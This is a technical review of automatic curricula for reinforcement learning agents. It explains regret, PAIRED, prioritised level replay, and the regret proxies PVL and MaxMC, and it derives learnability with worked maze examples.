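# Regret and learnability scores as unreliable proxies in automatic curricula

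## Training levels, regret and why regret must be estimated

Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it for the results of its actions. An automatic curriculum chooses or builds the tasks for this training and adjusts them as the program improves. Most such methods score every candidate task and train mainly on those that score highest, so the score should reflect how much the program could still gain from a task. In theory, the score to use is regret, the gap between the best possible result on a task and the program's current result. Nobody can compute regret outside very simple problems, so practical methods use substitutes ("proxies"). Some methods instead use learnability, a score that peaks on tasks the program solves half the time. Researchers disagree about how well any of these scores identifies the tasks worth training on.

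### Agents, levels and returns

The agent is the program that learns, and its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. Mazes are the standard test case. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) uses a grid of 15 by 15 tiles with a wall around the edge, which leaves 169 tiles for the agent's starting point, the goal and up to 50 pieces of wall. The agent observes a patch of 5 by 5 tiles and the direction it faces. If it reaches the goal at step M of a maximum of T, it receives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × M/T, so faster solutions get a higher reward. If time runs out, it receives nothing.

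An episode is one attempt at a level, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Most implementations also discount, so a reward that arrives t steps later is multiplied by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1 (0.995 in these mazes).

Each arrangement of start, goal and walls in the maze is a level. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, use the word for any concrete configuration of an environment, such as a race track. In a robot simulator, a level might fix the friction of the floor or the positions of the blocks an arm has to stack. There are far too many levels to train on one by one. With the start and goal in place, there are more than 10^40 ways to put 50 walls on the remaining 167 tiles of the maze.

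Dennis and colleagues describe such a family as an ordinary reinforcement learning environment with a set of free parameters, Θ. Each value θ in Θ gives one level, and the aim is to train one policy that does well on all of them, including levels not used in training. Unsupervised environment design (UED) is their name for the problem of turning Θ into a stream of training levels that suits the current policy.

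### Random levels and worst-case levels

The simplest way to choose training levels is domain randomisation, which draws them at random regardless of the agent. In the maze, it places the start, the goal and the walls uniformly at random. Jiang (2023) acknowledges in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* that this is often a strong baseline, and most papers on curricula compare against it.

Much of the training on random levels is wasted, though. Randomly scattered blocks rarely form corridors, so many random mazes soon become trivial for an agent that can step around an obstacle, and solving another one changes its policy very little. In other mazes, walls close off the goal, so every attempt returns zero and the returns don't distinguish good actions from bad ones. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) gives this waste as the reason to replay selected levels instead of always drawing fresh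 ones. Jiang also objects that the random distribution depends on the quirks of the program that generates the levels, and that the most useful levels may turn up rarely or never.

A generator trained to make levels hard drifts towards impossible ones, and the agent stops learning. Suppose a second learning program, called a minimax adversary, builds the mazes, and its reward rises as the agent's return falls. The easiest way for it to earn a high reward is to wall in the goal. An agent that moves at random will sometimes reach the goal of a difficult but solvable maze, so its average return there is slightly positive, whereas in a sealed maze it is exactly zero.

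### Regret and the minimax-regret game

Regret corrects this by comparing the agent with what the level allows. For a policy π on a level θ, with U for the expected return and π*_θ for the best policy on that level,

regret(π, θ) = U(π*_θ, θ) − U(π, θ).

Four invented mazes show the effect. They use the reward rule above, a limit of 250 steps and no discounting.

| Level | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
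|---|---|---|---|
| Open room, goal 10 steps away; the agent takes 12 | 0.964 | 0.957 | 0.007 |
| Short maze, 20 steps; the agent fails | 0.928 | 0 | 0.928 |
| Long maze, 100 steps; the agent fails | 0.640 | 0 | 0.640 |
| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A generator that minimises return scores the sealed maze the same as the other two failures, but the sealed maze has zero regret. Regret is also higher for the short maze than for the long one. This is the behaviour Dennis and colleagues hoped for, in which the easiest level that the agent still fails has the highest regret and the levels get harder as the agent improves. The ordering depends on the bonus for speed, because the short and long mazes would have the same regret if every success gave a return of exactly 1.

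The theory treats the curriculum as a game between two players. A teacher picks the level and receives the regret as its payoff; a student picks the policy and receives minus the regret. One side's gain is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. At a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can do better by changing its own choice alone, the student plays a minimax-regret policy:

π_MR = argmin over π of [ max over θ of regret(π, θ) ].

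In words, this is the policy whose worst regret on any level is as small as possible.

Dennis and colleagues use two small payoff tables to show how minimax regret differs from maximising the worst return and from sampling levels at random. In the first, policy A earns 0 on both of two levels, while policy B earns 100 on one and −1 on the other. Maximising the worst return selects A, whose worst return is 0 against B's −1. Minimax regret selects B, whose worst regret is 1 against A's 100. The second table has five levels. One policy earns 75 on each of them, and five rival policies each earn 100 on four levels and 0 on the fifth. Random sampling favours the rivals, which average 80. Minimax regret selects the steady policy, whose worst regret is 25 against the rivals' 100.

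The guarantee that made regret popular is that a minimax-regret policy succeeds on every solvable level. Dennis and colleagues prove this under three conditions. Returns must fall into two classes, successes between S_min and S_max and failures between F_min and F_max. The spread inside each class must be smaller than the gap between them, C = S_min − F_max. And a single policy must exist that succeeds on every solvable level. That policy's regret is below C on every level, because it never loses more than the spread inside a class. Any policy that fails a solvable level has a regret of at least C there, so it cannot be the minimax-regret policy.

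The maze reward above does not meet these conditions. Successes return between 0.1 and almost 1 and failures return 0, so the spread is almost 0.9 and the gap is only 0.1. Minimax regret could then select a policy that fails one very long maze, where the best possible return is 0.4, over a policy that solves every maze but has a regret of 0.5 on one of them because it takes a slow route. An undiscounted reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise does meet the conditions. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) states the same proviso about rewards and derives from it a minimum requirement for any proxy, that unsolvable levels must not score highly.

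The other condition is that training reaches the equilibrium. Student and teacher usually learn at the same time, each making small updates while the other changes, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of learning may not converge. The theorem also doesn't guarantee how fast the student learns on the way to equilibrium. Even with exact regret, training can stall if the student's regret cannot fall any further on the top-ranked levels.

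### Why regret is out of reach

Computing regret on a level requires the return of the best policy for that level. In a small grid maze, a shortest-path search can find it. In a physics simulator or a game with other players, the only general way to find it is to train an agent to optimality on that one level, and a curriculum may have to rank thousands of levels every few minutes. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, call the computation intractable in all but the simplest tasks. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* points out that even determining whether a level can be solved is often intractable in complex environments.

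PAIRED, the method Dennis and colleagues propose, replaces the optimal policy with a second agent, the antagonist, which trains on the same levels. The generator's reward is the antagonist's return minus the student's. Because no policy beats the optimal one, this difference cannot exceed the true regret in expectation. It understates regret most where both agents fail. A solvable maze that neither agent has learned to solve scores zero, the same as an unsolvable one. The equilibrium proof also needs the extra assumption that the antagonist and the generator together play a best response to the student. Jiang notes that this three-player game has equilibria that the original game lacks. For example, the generator could propose only one level, which both agents have mastered.

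### Prioritised level replay and ACCEL

Most later work drops the trained generator and selects from randomly generated levels. The standard method is prioritised level replay (PLR), which Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel introduced in *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) before anyone connected it to regret. Its loop has four steps.

1. Sample. With some probability the algorithm draws a new random level. Otherwise it goes to step 4.
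2. Score. The agent plays the level, and the algorithm computes a score from the record of that episode.
3. Store. The level enters a buffer along with its score and the time of the visit. In later versions the buffer has a fixed size, and low-scoring levels drop out.
4. Replay. The algorithm draws a level from the buffer, trains the agent on it and updates its score.

The draw in step 4 mixes two distributions:

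P(level i) = (1 − ρ) × P_S(i) + ρ × P_C(i).

P_S favours levels with high scores. It is proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β), where the highest-scoring level has rank 1 and β is a temperature. P_C favours levels that have not been visited recently, because their scores were computed with an older policy. It is proportional to the number of episodes since the level's last visit. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses this rule, including the reciprocal ranks.

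Because the rule uses ranks, a proxy could be wrong by a factor of ten on every level and still produce the same curriculum, provided it kept the levels in the right order. Mistakes near the top of the order, however, have a large effect on replay. Jiang reports β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3 for his maze experiments. With β = 0.1, the weight of rank 2 is (1/2)^10, about a thousandth of the weight of rank 1, so nearly all of the score-based share, 70 per cent of replays, goes to whichever level is currently ranked first.

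As first published, PLR trained the agent on new random levels as well as replayed ones. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues showed that this weakens the link to minimax regret. If the buffer always supplies the levels with the highest regret, and a share p of training episodes comes from it, then at equilibrium the agent's worst-case regret is within 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p) of the best achievable, where B⁻ and B⁺ bound the possible returns. For returns between 0 and 1, p = 0.5 gives a margin of 1, which is the largest possible regret, so the bound guarantees nothing. At p = 0.95 the margin is 0.1. It falls to zero if the agent trains only on replayed levels, so their variant, Robust PLR, plays random levels only to score them and doesn't update the policy from those episodes. The proof assumes the buffer uses exact regret, which practical scores don't provide.

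Random sampling also has trouble finding good candidates once the agent is competent, since few random mazes are then hard enough. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which adds an editing step. After the agent has trained on a replayed level, ACCEL makes a few random changes to it, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the goal. The agent plays the edited level without learning from it, and the level enters the buffer if its score is high enough. In the mazes, ACCEL starts from empty rooms, and complexity builds up over many generations of edits. The method relies on the assumption that regret varies smoothly, so that a small edit to a high-regret level usually gives another high-regret level. The score has more influence than in PLR because it controls which levels enter the buffer and which ones the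 agent replays, and the replayed levels are then edited to make new ones. A level with a mistakenly high score can therefore be used to generate further levels.

### Value function, temporal-difference error and advantage

The loop can use any function of the episode as its score. *TRACED* (2025) lists several that researchers have tried, including measures of how evenly the policy spreads probability across actions. The most common scores are based on the value function, which the agent already computes for training.

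A value function V takes the agent's present situation and gives a prediction of the return it will collect from there under its current policy. It is a neural network that trains alongside the policy. The temporal-difference (TD) error at step t measures how far one step of experience departs from the prediction:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

where r_t is the reward at that step and s_t the situation. Take a maze that the agent solves in three steps, with a reward of 1 at the end, and set γ to 1 for simplicity. Suppose the predictions along the way are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4.

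| Step | Prediction V | Reward | TD error | Advantage (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5 | −0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 0.6 |

The first move led to a state that looked better than expected, and the second led to one that looked worse. The last move reached a goal that the network had predicted was unlikely.

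An advantage is the amount by which an action turns out better than the policy's average from the same situation. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) computes it from the TD errors, adding up the present one and all later ones, with each further step shrunk by another factor of γλ:

A_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

The last column shows this sum, computed backwards from the final step. With λ = 0, the advantage is the TD error, which depends heavily on the network's next prediction. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is the actual return minus the first prediction, which at step 0 is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Later predictions don't bias this estimate, but it varies more from one episode to the next. Practitioners pick a λ between 0 and 1.

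Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel scored a level by the average absolute size of these advantages, here (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.6)/3, or about 0.37. They reasoned that on levels at the edge of the agent's ability, the returns keep changing, so the predictions stay inaccurate. On levels far beyond its ability, every attempt fails, the network learns to predict failure, and the errors shrink. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues objected that this score does not in general correspond to regret and can favour policies with erratic results. They replaced it with two estimates of regret: positive value loss, which counts only the moments in an episode that go better than predicted, and maximum Monte Carlo, which compares the prediction with the best return so far on the level. Both still subtract V, so an error in the value network directly affects the score.

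## What the regret formulas measure

PAIRED estimates regret by comparing the returns of two agents. It therefore needs no value function, and its errors come from the second agent. Positive value loss (PVL) and maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) use a single agent and take its value predictions as the baseline. None of these estimates can identify a solvable level that every agent involved still fails.

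### The gap between two agents

Dennis and colleagues define their estimate as

gap(θ) = U(π_A, θ) − U(π_P, θ),

where π_A is the antagonist and π_P is the student, which they call the protagonist. The definition assumes that the antagonist has trained to optimality on the level θ, in which case the gap equals the regret. The algorithm doesn't meet this assumption. The generator proposes a new level for each training batch, both agents play a few episodes on it, and then the agents and the generator all update. Adding and subtracting the optimal return shows the cost:

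gap(θ) = regret(π_P, θ) − regret(π_A, θ).

The estimate, which is the antagonist's return minus the student's, is lower than the student's regret by the antagonist's own regret. For example, if a solvable level gives a reward of 1 for success, and the student solves it in 50 per cent of attempts and the antagonist in 60 per cent, the estimate is 0.1 but the student's regret is 0.5.

The two agents tend to fail on the same levels because their training is almost the same. Dennis and colleagues give both the same network, with a recurrent layer that serves as memory, and the same limited view of the maze. Both play the same levels and learn with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. They differ in their random starting weights and in the actions they happen to try. If neither has learned to back out of a dead end, the gap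 between their returns is zero on every maze that requires it.

Dennis and colleagues also worried that the antagonist might get stuck and stop learning, which would limit how complex the generated levels could become. They tested one remedy that used a population of agents and took the best agent's return minus the population's average, and another that kept two agents and treated whichever did better on a level as the antagonist. Over five random seeds, both versions produced less complex mazes than the original method and transferred less well to new ones, although they still beat random levels and minimax training. They attribute this to the changing antagonist, which prevents the coordination with the generator that the equilibrium proof requires. They also prove a weaker result that doesn't require coordination. At any Nash equilibrium, the student does at least as well as the antagonist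 on every level, since it could always copy the antagonist's policy. This guarantees little about the student if the antagonist performs poorly.

Returns also vary between episodes. To reduce this noise, Dennis and colleagues have each agent play a level several times, and they subtract the student's average return from the antagonist's best. Using the best return changes the quantity they estimate. Suppose the agents have identical policies, each solves the level with probability p, and the antagonist gets four attempts. The expected estimate is 1 − (1 − p)⁴ − p, although the true gap between the agents is zero. The estimate is 0.44 at p = 0.5, close to the student's regret of 0.5, but only 0.24 at p = 0.1, where the regret is 0.9. So taking the best attempt makes up for some of the antagonist's weakness, provided that at least one attempt succeeds.

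The estimate can also be positive when the true regret is zero. On a level decided by a coin toss, every policy, including the optimal one, averages 0.5. In 15 cases out of 16, the best of four attempts still scores 1, so the estimate again averages 0.44.

A further adjustment clips negative gaps to zero. Dennis and colleagues tried it as a way to reduce noise, and their parameter search selected it for both sets of maze experiments. If two identical agents each make one attempt and succeed with probability p, the gap is +1 with probability p(1 − p) and −1 with the same probability. Clipping therefore raises the average gap from 0 to p(1 − p), which is the formula for learnability.

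A large gap indicates room for improvement, but the levels with the largest gaps may be those that happen to suit the antagonist. Jiang and colleagues observed this in a car-racing simulator, where the PAIRED generator drifted towards simple tracks that favoured the antagonist. The student got worse until it could no longer drive the easier tracks of the original game. On 20 copies of Formula One circuits, PAIRED students had a mean return of 19, against 341 for students trained on random tracks. This comparison doesn't show that the gap caused the difference, since Jiang and colleagues also suspect that reinforcement learning is a poor way to train the generator.

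### L1 value loss and positive value loss

The original score for prioritised level replay (PLR), the average absolute advantage, is the L1 value loss:

L1 = (1/T) × Σ |A_t|.

PVL keeps the positive advantages and counts the negative ones as zero:

PVL = (1/T) × Σ max(A_t, 0).

In the three-step maze from the previous section, PVL is 0.30 and L1 loss is 0.37. Both take little compute because they need only one episode and the agent's existing value function.

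Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the L1 loss may be good for training the value function quickly. They argue for PVL on the grounds that an episode whose return exceeds the value function's prediction shows that a higher return is possible, so the excess indicates how far the policy could improve. They also call the estimate "highly biased" because it uses returns from the agent's current policy, which may be far from optimal. They describe PVL as selecting levels optimistically with respect to that policy.

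*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* objects that PVL is high where the student does better than expected, whereas the student usually does worse than expected on a challenging level. The resulting advantages are negative, and PVL sets them to zero.

When the value function is exact, the advantages at any given state average zero, because the prediction is the average outcome. The positive and negative parts therefore balance, so the expected positive part is half the expected absolute value. Apart from the effect of episodes having different lengths, PVL is then half the L1 loss and ranks the levels in the same order. Dropping the negative advantages makes a difference mainly where the predictions are wrong.

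With exact predictions, PVL measures how much the outcomes vary around their average, while regret measures how far that average is from the optimum. For example, a student might always take 150 steps through a maze that it could solve in 30. Under the reward rule of Dennis and colleagues, with a limit of 250 steps, it earns 0.46 each time and the best policy earns 0.89, so the regret is 0.43. With no discounting and an accurate value function, the student never does better than predicted, so PVL is zero.

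### Maximum Monte Carlo

MaxMC replaces the return of the current episode with the highest return the agent has ever obtained on the level:

MaxMC = (1/T) × Σ (R_max − V(s_t)).

The curriculum has to store R_max, the best past return, for each level and update it after every visit. In the three-step maze, with R_max = 1 and predictions of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, the MaxMC score is (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.6)/3 = 0.4. Jiang and colleagues introduced MaxMC to reduce PVL's bias, since R_max does not depend on the current policy. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, gives the same reason for using it.

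MaxMC's main advantage over PVL is on levels that the agent has forgotten. Suppose the agent used to solve a maze but now fails every time, and the value function correctly predicts a return of zero. PVL is zero because no attempt goes better than predicted. MaxMC is 1, which is the regret.

On levels that the agent hasn't mastered, MaxMC depends on luck. If the agent has a 10 per cent chance of solving a level on each attempt, the chance that R_max reflects a success is 41 per cent after five attempts and 65 per cent after ten. Until the first success, R_max is zero and the score is zero or negative. In PLR, a low score on the first attempt can keep the level out of the buffer, and the agent may never attempt it again. The student that always takes 150 steps is a problem for MaxMC as well, because R_max and the prediction are both 0.46 and the score is therefore zero.

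The averaged formula also assumes that the whole reward arrives at the end. In the car-racing simulator, the agent earns 1000/L for each of the L pieces of track it reaches and loses 0.1 per time step. Without the time penalty, a perfect driver would have 500 points halfway round, and its value function would correctly predict 500 more. Since R_max is 1000, the formula would record a shortfall of 500 at that moment, and about the same when averaged over the lap. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* concludes that MaxMC suits only environments that give their reward at the final step. Jiang and colleagues worked around this by comparing R_max only with V(s_0), the prediction at the start of the episode. The perfect driver then scores zero, but the score depends on a single prediction, made when the agent has observed least of the level.

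In games with an opponent, the best past return can also go out of date. If a student beat an early, weak version of its opponent on some level, that win still counts as R_max even if the student has no chance of beating the current version there. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023) point out in *MAESTRO* that regret estimates become inaccurate when the other player's policy changes during training. Their method keeps frozen copies of past opponents and gives each its own buffer of levels, so every stored estimate refers to an opponent that no longer changes.

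Jiang and colleagues describe both PVL and MaxMC as effective in practice and chose between them by parameter search. For PLR, they selected MaxMC in the mazes and PVL in car racing.

### A worked example

A simplified, hypothetical case allows a direct comparison of the scores with regret. The reward is 1 for success at the end of the episode and 0 otherwise, with no discounting and with λ = 1 for the advantages. The value function predicts the same number v at every step. The agent solves the level with probability p, so the regret on a solvable level is 1 − p.

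With these assumptions, every advantage in a successful episode is 1 − v and every advantage in a failed one is −v. The expected scores follow:

- L1 = p(1 − v) + (1 − p)v
- PVL = p(1 − v)
- MaxMC = 1 − v if the agent has ever solved the level, and −v if it has not

Now suppose that the value function predicts 0.6 on every level.

| Level | p | Regret | L1 | PVL | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
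| Mastered | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Solved once in ten attempts | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Solvable, never yet solved | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.60 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.60 |

PVL ranks the levels by success rate, which puts the solvable ones in the reverse order of their regret. MaxMC gives the same score to every level that the agent has solved at least once, so it cannot distinguish a mastered level from one that the agent nearly always fails. The L1 loss ranks the solvable levels correctly here, but it gives its top score to the impossible level because the network in this example hasn't learned to predict failure there.

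The results depend heavily on the value function predicting 0.6 for every level. If it instead predicts each level's true success rate, v = p, the L1 loss becomes 2p(1 − p), PVL becomes p(1 − p), and MaxMC becomes 1 − p on any level the agent has solved before.

| Level | p | Regret | L1 | PVL | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
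| Solved once in ten attempts | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Solvable, never yet solved | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With perfect predictions, MaxMC equals the true regret on every level the agent has solved at least once. PVL equals learnability, so it still ranks levels solved half the time above harder ones with more regret. Mastered levels score zero on all three measures, so their high scores in the first table came entirely from errors in the value function.

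When a half-solved level is compared with a mastered one, it takes a smaller prediction error to change the ranking under PVL than under MaxMC. Suppose the prediction for the half-solved level is correct at 0.5. Its PVL is 0.25, so the mastered level overtakes it once the mastered level's prediction falls below 0.75. Its MaxMC score is 0.5, so the mastered level's prediction has to fall below 0.5. The thresholds differ because PVL also multiplies the half-solved level's score by its success rate.

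### How real episodes differ from the example

Practical implementations set λ below 1, which makes PVL depend on episode length. Jiang and colleagues use 0.95 in the mazes and 0.9 in car racing. With a constant prediction, the only nonzero temporal-difference error comes at the final step, and its contribution shrinks by a factor of λ for each step back towards the start. On a mastered level, where regret is zero, PVL with v = 0.6 and λ = 0.95 is 0.26 if the solution takes 20 steps and 0.08 if it takes 100.

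Discounting has a similar effect on MaxMC. On a mastered 100-step level with a reward of 1 at the end and a discount factor of 0.995, exact predictions rise from about 0.6 at the start to 1 at the goal and average 0.79. MaxMC is then about −0.18 if the stored best return is discounted to the start of the episode, and about 0.21 if that return is the undiscounted reward of 1. On a 10-step level, both versions are within 0.03 of zero.

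A real value function also changes its prediction during an episode. If the prediction rises steadily from 0.6 to 1 as the agent nears the goal, the mastered level in the first table scores about 0.2 on PVL and MaxMC instead of 0.4. These changes can also produce positive scores on failed attempts, so even an impossible level can have a PVL slightly above zero. Suppose the agent turns a corner and the prediction jumps from 0.2 to 0.6, where it stays for 20 steps until time runs out. With λ = 0.95 and no discounting, the advantage at the corner is 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.95²⁰, or about 0.19.

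The example also leaves out the mazes' speed bonus, so it cannot show the regret of an agent that always succeeds but takes long routes.

The example uses expected scores, but PLR, as Jiang and colleagues describe it, updates a level's score from the latest episode. With v = 0.6, a level solved half the time gets a PVL of 0.4 after a success and 0 after a failure, while a mastered level gets 0.4 every time. The half-solved level therefore never scores higher than the mastered one, and it scores lower after every failure.

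### Why the predictions are wrong

Partial observation keeps the value function's errors from fading with more training. The maze agent sees a 5 by 5 patch of tiles (7 by 7 in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues) out of a 13 by 13 interior, so many levels look the same to it at the start of an episode. The network's best possible prediction is the average return over all the levels that match what the agent has seen.

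Suppose two solvable levels begin with the same view and are equally common, and the agent always solves one and always fails the other. The best possible first prediction of the return is 0.5 for both. If nothing the agent sees during the episode tells them apart, the level it solves scores 0.5 on both PVL and MaxMC, while the level it fails scores 0 on PVL and −0.5 on MaxMC. The regret is 0 on the solved level and 1 on the failed one, so both scores rank the levels in the wrong order, even though the network's predictions are right on average.

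As the episode goes on, the recurrent layer can store what the agent has passed, and the agent's predictions for the two levels can diverge. But both formulas average over all steps, including the early ones. If the agent identifies the mastered level after a third of the episode and then predicts success with certainty, the level still scores about 0.17.

Rutherford and colleagues hypothesize that poor value estimation is the root cause of the unreliable scores they found in JaxNav, a simulated robot-navigation environment. The robot observes distance readings from a laser scanner, its own speed and the direction of the goal, so it can't see the whole map. They argue that this makes it hard for the agent to estimate the value of its situation, which makes PVL and MaxMC noisy. The formulas support part of this hypothesis. If the value prediction is the same for all levels, PVL rises with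 the success rate, and Rutherford and colleagues found that the proxies follow the success rate.

Replay adds another source of error. Under Robust PLR, the value network learns only from levels in the buffer, but the scoring method also uses its predictions on new random levels. If the buffer holds mostly difficult mazes, the network may underestimate the agent's return on an easy new one. When the agent solves that maze, its return exceeds the prediction, so the easy maze gets a high score.

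### Levels the agent has never solved

Better predictions would not help the scores identify solvable levels that the agent always fails. In the second table, these levels score zero on every measure, as the impossible level does, even though their regret is the highest possible. Every attempt returns zero whether the goal is sealed off or just hard to find, so R_max is zero and no outcome exceeds an accurate prediction.

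PVL and MaxMC usefully give impossible levels low scores, but *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* observes that they do so only by favouring levels with high returns, which in practice are levels the agent already solves with high probability. The paper proposes a replacement score, maximised negative advantage, to try to find harder levels. Samvelyan calls misestimated regret a "fundamental challenge" for the field and describes two ways it can misdirect a curriculum. The generator may concentrate on tasks where the agent does badly because of randomness, such as the coin-toss level, or overlook tasks the agent could learn from, such as the never-solved maze.

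Whether a level counts as "never solved" or "rarely solved" also depends on how many attempts the agent gets. If the agent solves a level once in 100 attempts on average, it needs 69 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. With exact predictions, the level's PVL is about 0.01, and its MaxMC is 0.99 once the agent has succeeded.

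## Learnability: derivation and sampling error

To compute a level's learnability, the curriculum lets the agent attempt the level several times, takes the fraction of successes, p, and calculates p(1 − p). A level that the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, the maximum. One that it solves in 10 or 90 per cent of attempts scores 0.09, and one that it always or never solves scores 0. The score uses no value function, so poor value predictions cannot distort it. However, the estimate of p can be inaccurate because it comes from a limited number of attempts, and a middling success rate doesn't always mean that the agent can improve.

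### Goals of intermediate difficulty

The preference for half-solved tasks is older than UED. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained simulated robots to reach many different positions, with a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise. Each target position, or goal, is a level in the sense used here. Most goals drawn at random were impossible or still too hard for the robot, so it earned no reward and learned little from trying them.

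Florensa and colleagues therefore trained on goals that the current policy reached with a probability p between 0.1 and 0.9. The lower limit ensures that the agent receives enough reward to learn from, and the upper limit keeps it from repeatedly practising a few mastered goals. Any lower limit below 0.25 and any upper limit above 0.75 gave much the same result. Since p lies between 0.1 and 0.9 exactly when p(1 − p) is at least 0.09, the rule selects goals by learnability, but it gives every selected goal the same priority.

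To find such goals, Florensa and colleagues estimated p from the attempts in the previous training iteration and trained a neural network to generate similar goals. Only about 20 per cent of the training goals were inside the band at any time, but the robots learned almost as well as in a far less efficient version that drew random feasible goals and tested each one before using it.

The method relies on the explicit assumption that if the agent can reach a goal at all, some policy reaches it reliably. Its designers consider this reasonable for practical robotics.

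### ProCuRL and the best achievable success rate

Tzannetos, Gomes Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the band with a formula. They took the idea from educational psychology, where the "zone of proximal development" refers to tasks that are neither too hard nor too easy for the learner. Their method, ProCuRL, gives a level the score

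p(p* − p),

where p* is the success rate of the best policy on that level. If a success earns 1 and a failure 0, then p* − p is the regret, so ProCuRL multiplies the agent's success rate by its regret.

Tzannetos and colleagues derive the formula for two simplified learners. One faces levels that consist of a single choice between two actions. The right action reaches the goal with probability p*, and the wrong one never does. For each level, the agent stores two numbers, one per action, and a softmax function turns them into q, the probability of choosing the right action. Its success rate is then p = p*q. The agent learns with REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm. After a success with learning rate η, REINFORCE raises the number for the right action by η(1 − q) and lowers the other by the same amount. After a failure, the numbers stay as they were. A success therefore moves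 the agent 2η(1 − q) closer to the best policy, and since successes occur with probability p, the expected improvement is

2ηp(1 − q) = 2ηp(1 − p/p*).

If p* = 1 on every level, this is 2ηp(1 − p), so choosing the level with the highest learnability gives the largest expected improvement at that step.

This result measures improvement as distance between parameters. If improvement is instead measured as the rise in success rate, the expected gain for a small η is 2η[p(1 − p)]². Levels rank the same under both measures, but the second gives relatively less value to levels far from p = 0.5. A level with p = 0.1 has 36 per cent of the learnability of a level with p = 0.5, but only 13 per cent of its expected gain in success rate.

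The other learner is more abstract. Its success rate on each level is a number that training changes directly, closing a fraction α of the gap to p* after a success and a smaller fraction β after a failure. The expected improvement is

αp(p* − p) + β(1 − p)(p* − p).

With α = 1 and β = 0 this is the ProCuRL score, and its peak at p = 0.5 depends on that choice. If p* = 1 and a failure closes a fifth as much of the gap as a success, the best level has a success rate of 0.375. If a failure closes at least half as much, the best levels are ones the agent never solves. So this score suits agents that learn almost entirely from success, which is plausible when the only reward comes at the goal.

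Both derivations also assume that training on one level doesn't change performance on any other. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025), which applies learnability to language models, acknowledges the REINFORCE result but describes its setting as very simplified.

p* is as hard to obtain as regret, so Tzannetos and colleagues set it to 1, which gives p(1 − p). They acknowledge that the simplified score can fail when every p* is below 0.5. Suppose the best policy succeeds in 40 per cent of attempts on every level. The original score peaks at p = 0.2, halfway to the optimum. The simplified score keeps rising up to p = 0.4, so it is highest on the levels where the agent has nothing left to learn.

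They tested two versions. One estimates p from extra attempts, and the other avoids them by using the value function's first prediction, V, in the formula V(1 − V). Both select levels at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with the score, because always taking the top level is brittle when the estimates contain errors. In a task of steering a point mass through a gate, the version with extra attempts reached a mean reward of 0.84 after a million training steps, but used 17.4 million steps in total. The value-function version reached 0.71 with no extra steps, about the same as PLR (0.69) and well above random selection (0.36). In a grid-world task the four results were closer together, at 0.76, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.64.

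Tzannetos and colleagues also tried each factor of the formula alone. When they favoured levels with a high p, the agent reached 0.50 in the first task and 0.11 in the second. When they favoured levels with a high 1 − p, it reached 0.01 in both.

The version that takes less compute again has the problem of partial observation. For the two look-alike levels of the previous section, one always solved and the other always failed, the best possible prediction V is 0.5, so V(1 − V) is 0.25 although the true learnability of both is zero. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) makes the same objection to predicting success rates for language-model questions, since a question with a predicted rate near one half may not have that success rate. The method therefore trains its predictor on how much the outcomes of repeated attempts varied.

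### Expected improvement and variance

Rutherford and colleagues adopt p(1 − p) for levels that give a reward only at the goal. They cite the ProCuRL derivation and add two arguments of their own.

One justification for the learnability score p(1 − p) is that p is the agent's chance of a positive learning experience and 1 − p is the most it can still improve, so their product is the expected improvement. Taken literally, this assumes that one success closes the whole gap, which is the case α = 1 and β = 0 in the abstract learner above. For ranking levels, it is enough that each success closes the same fraction of the gap on every level and that failures close none of it. Perfect success must also be possible, since otherwise 1 − p overstates the room for improvement.

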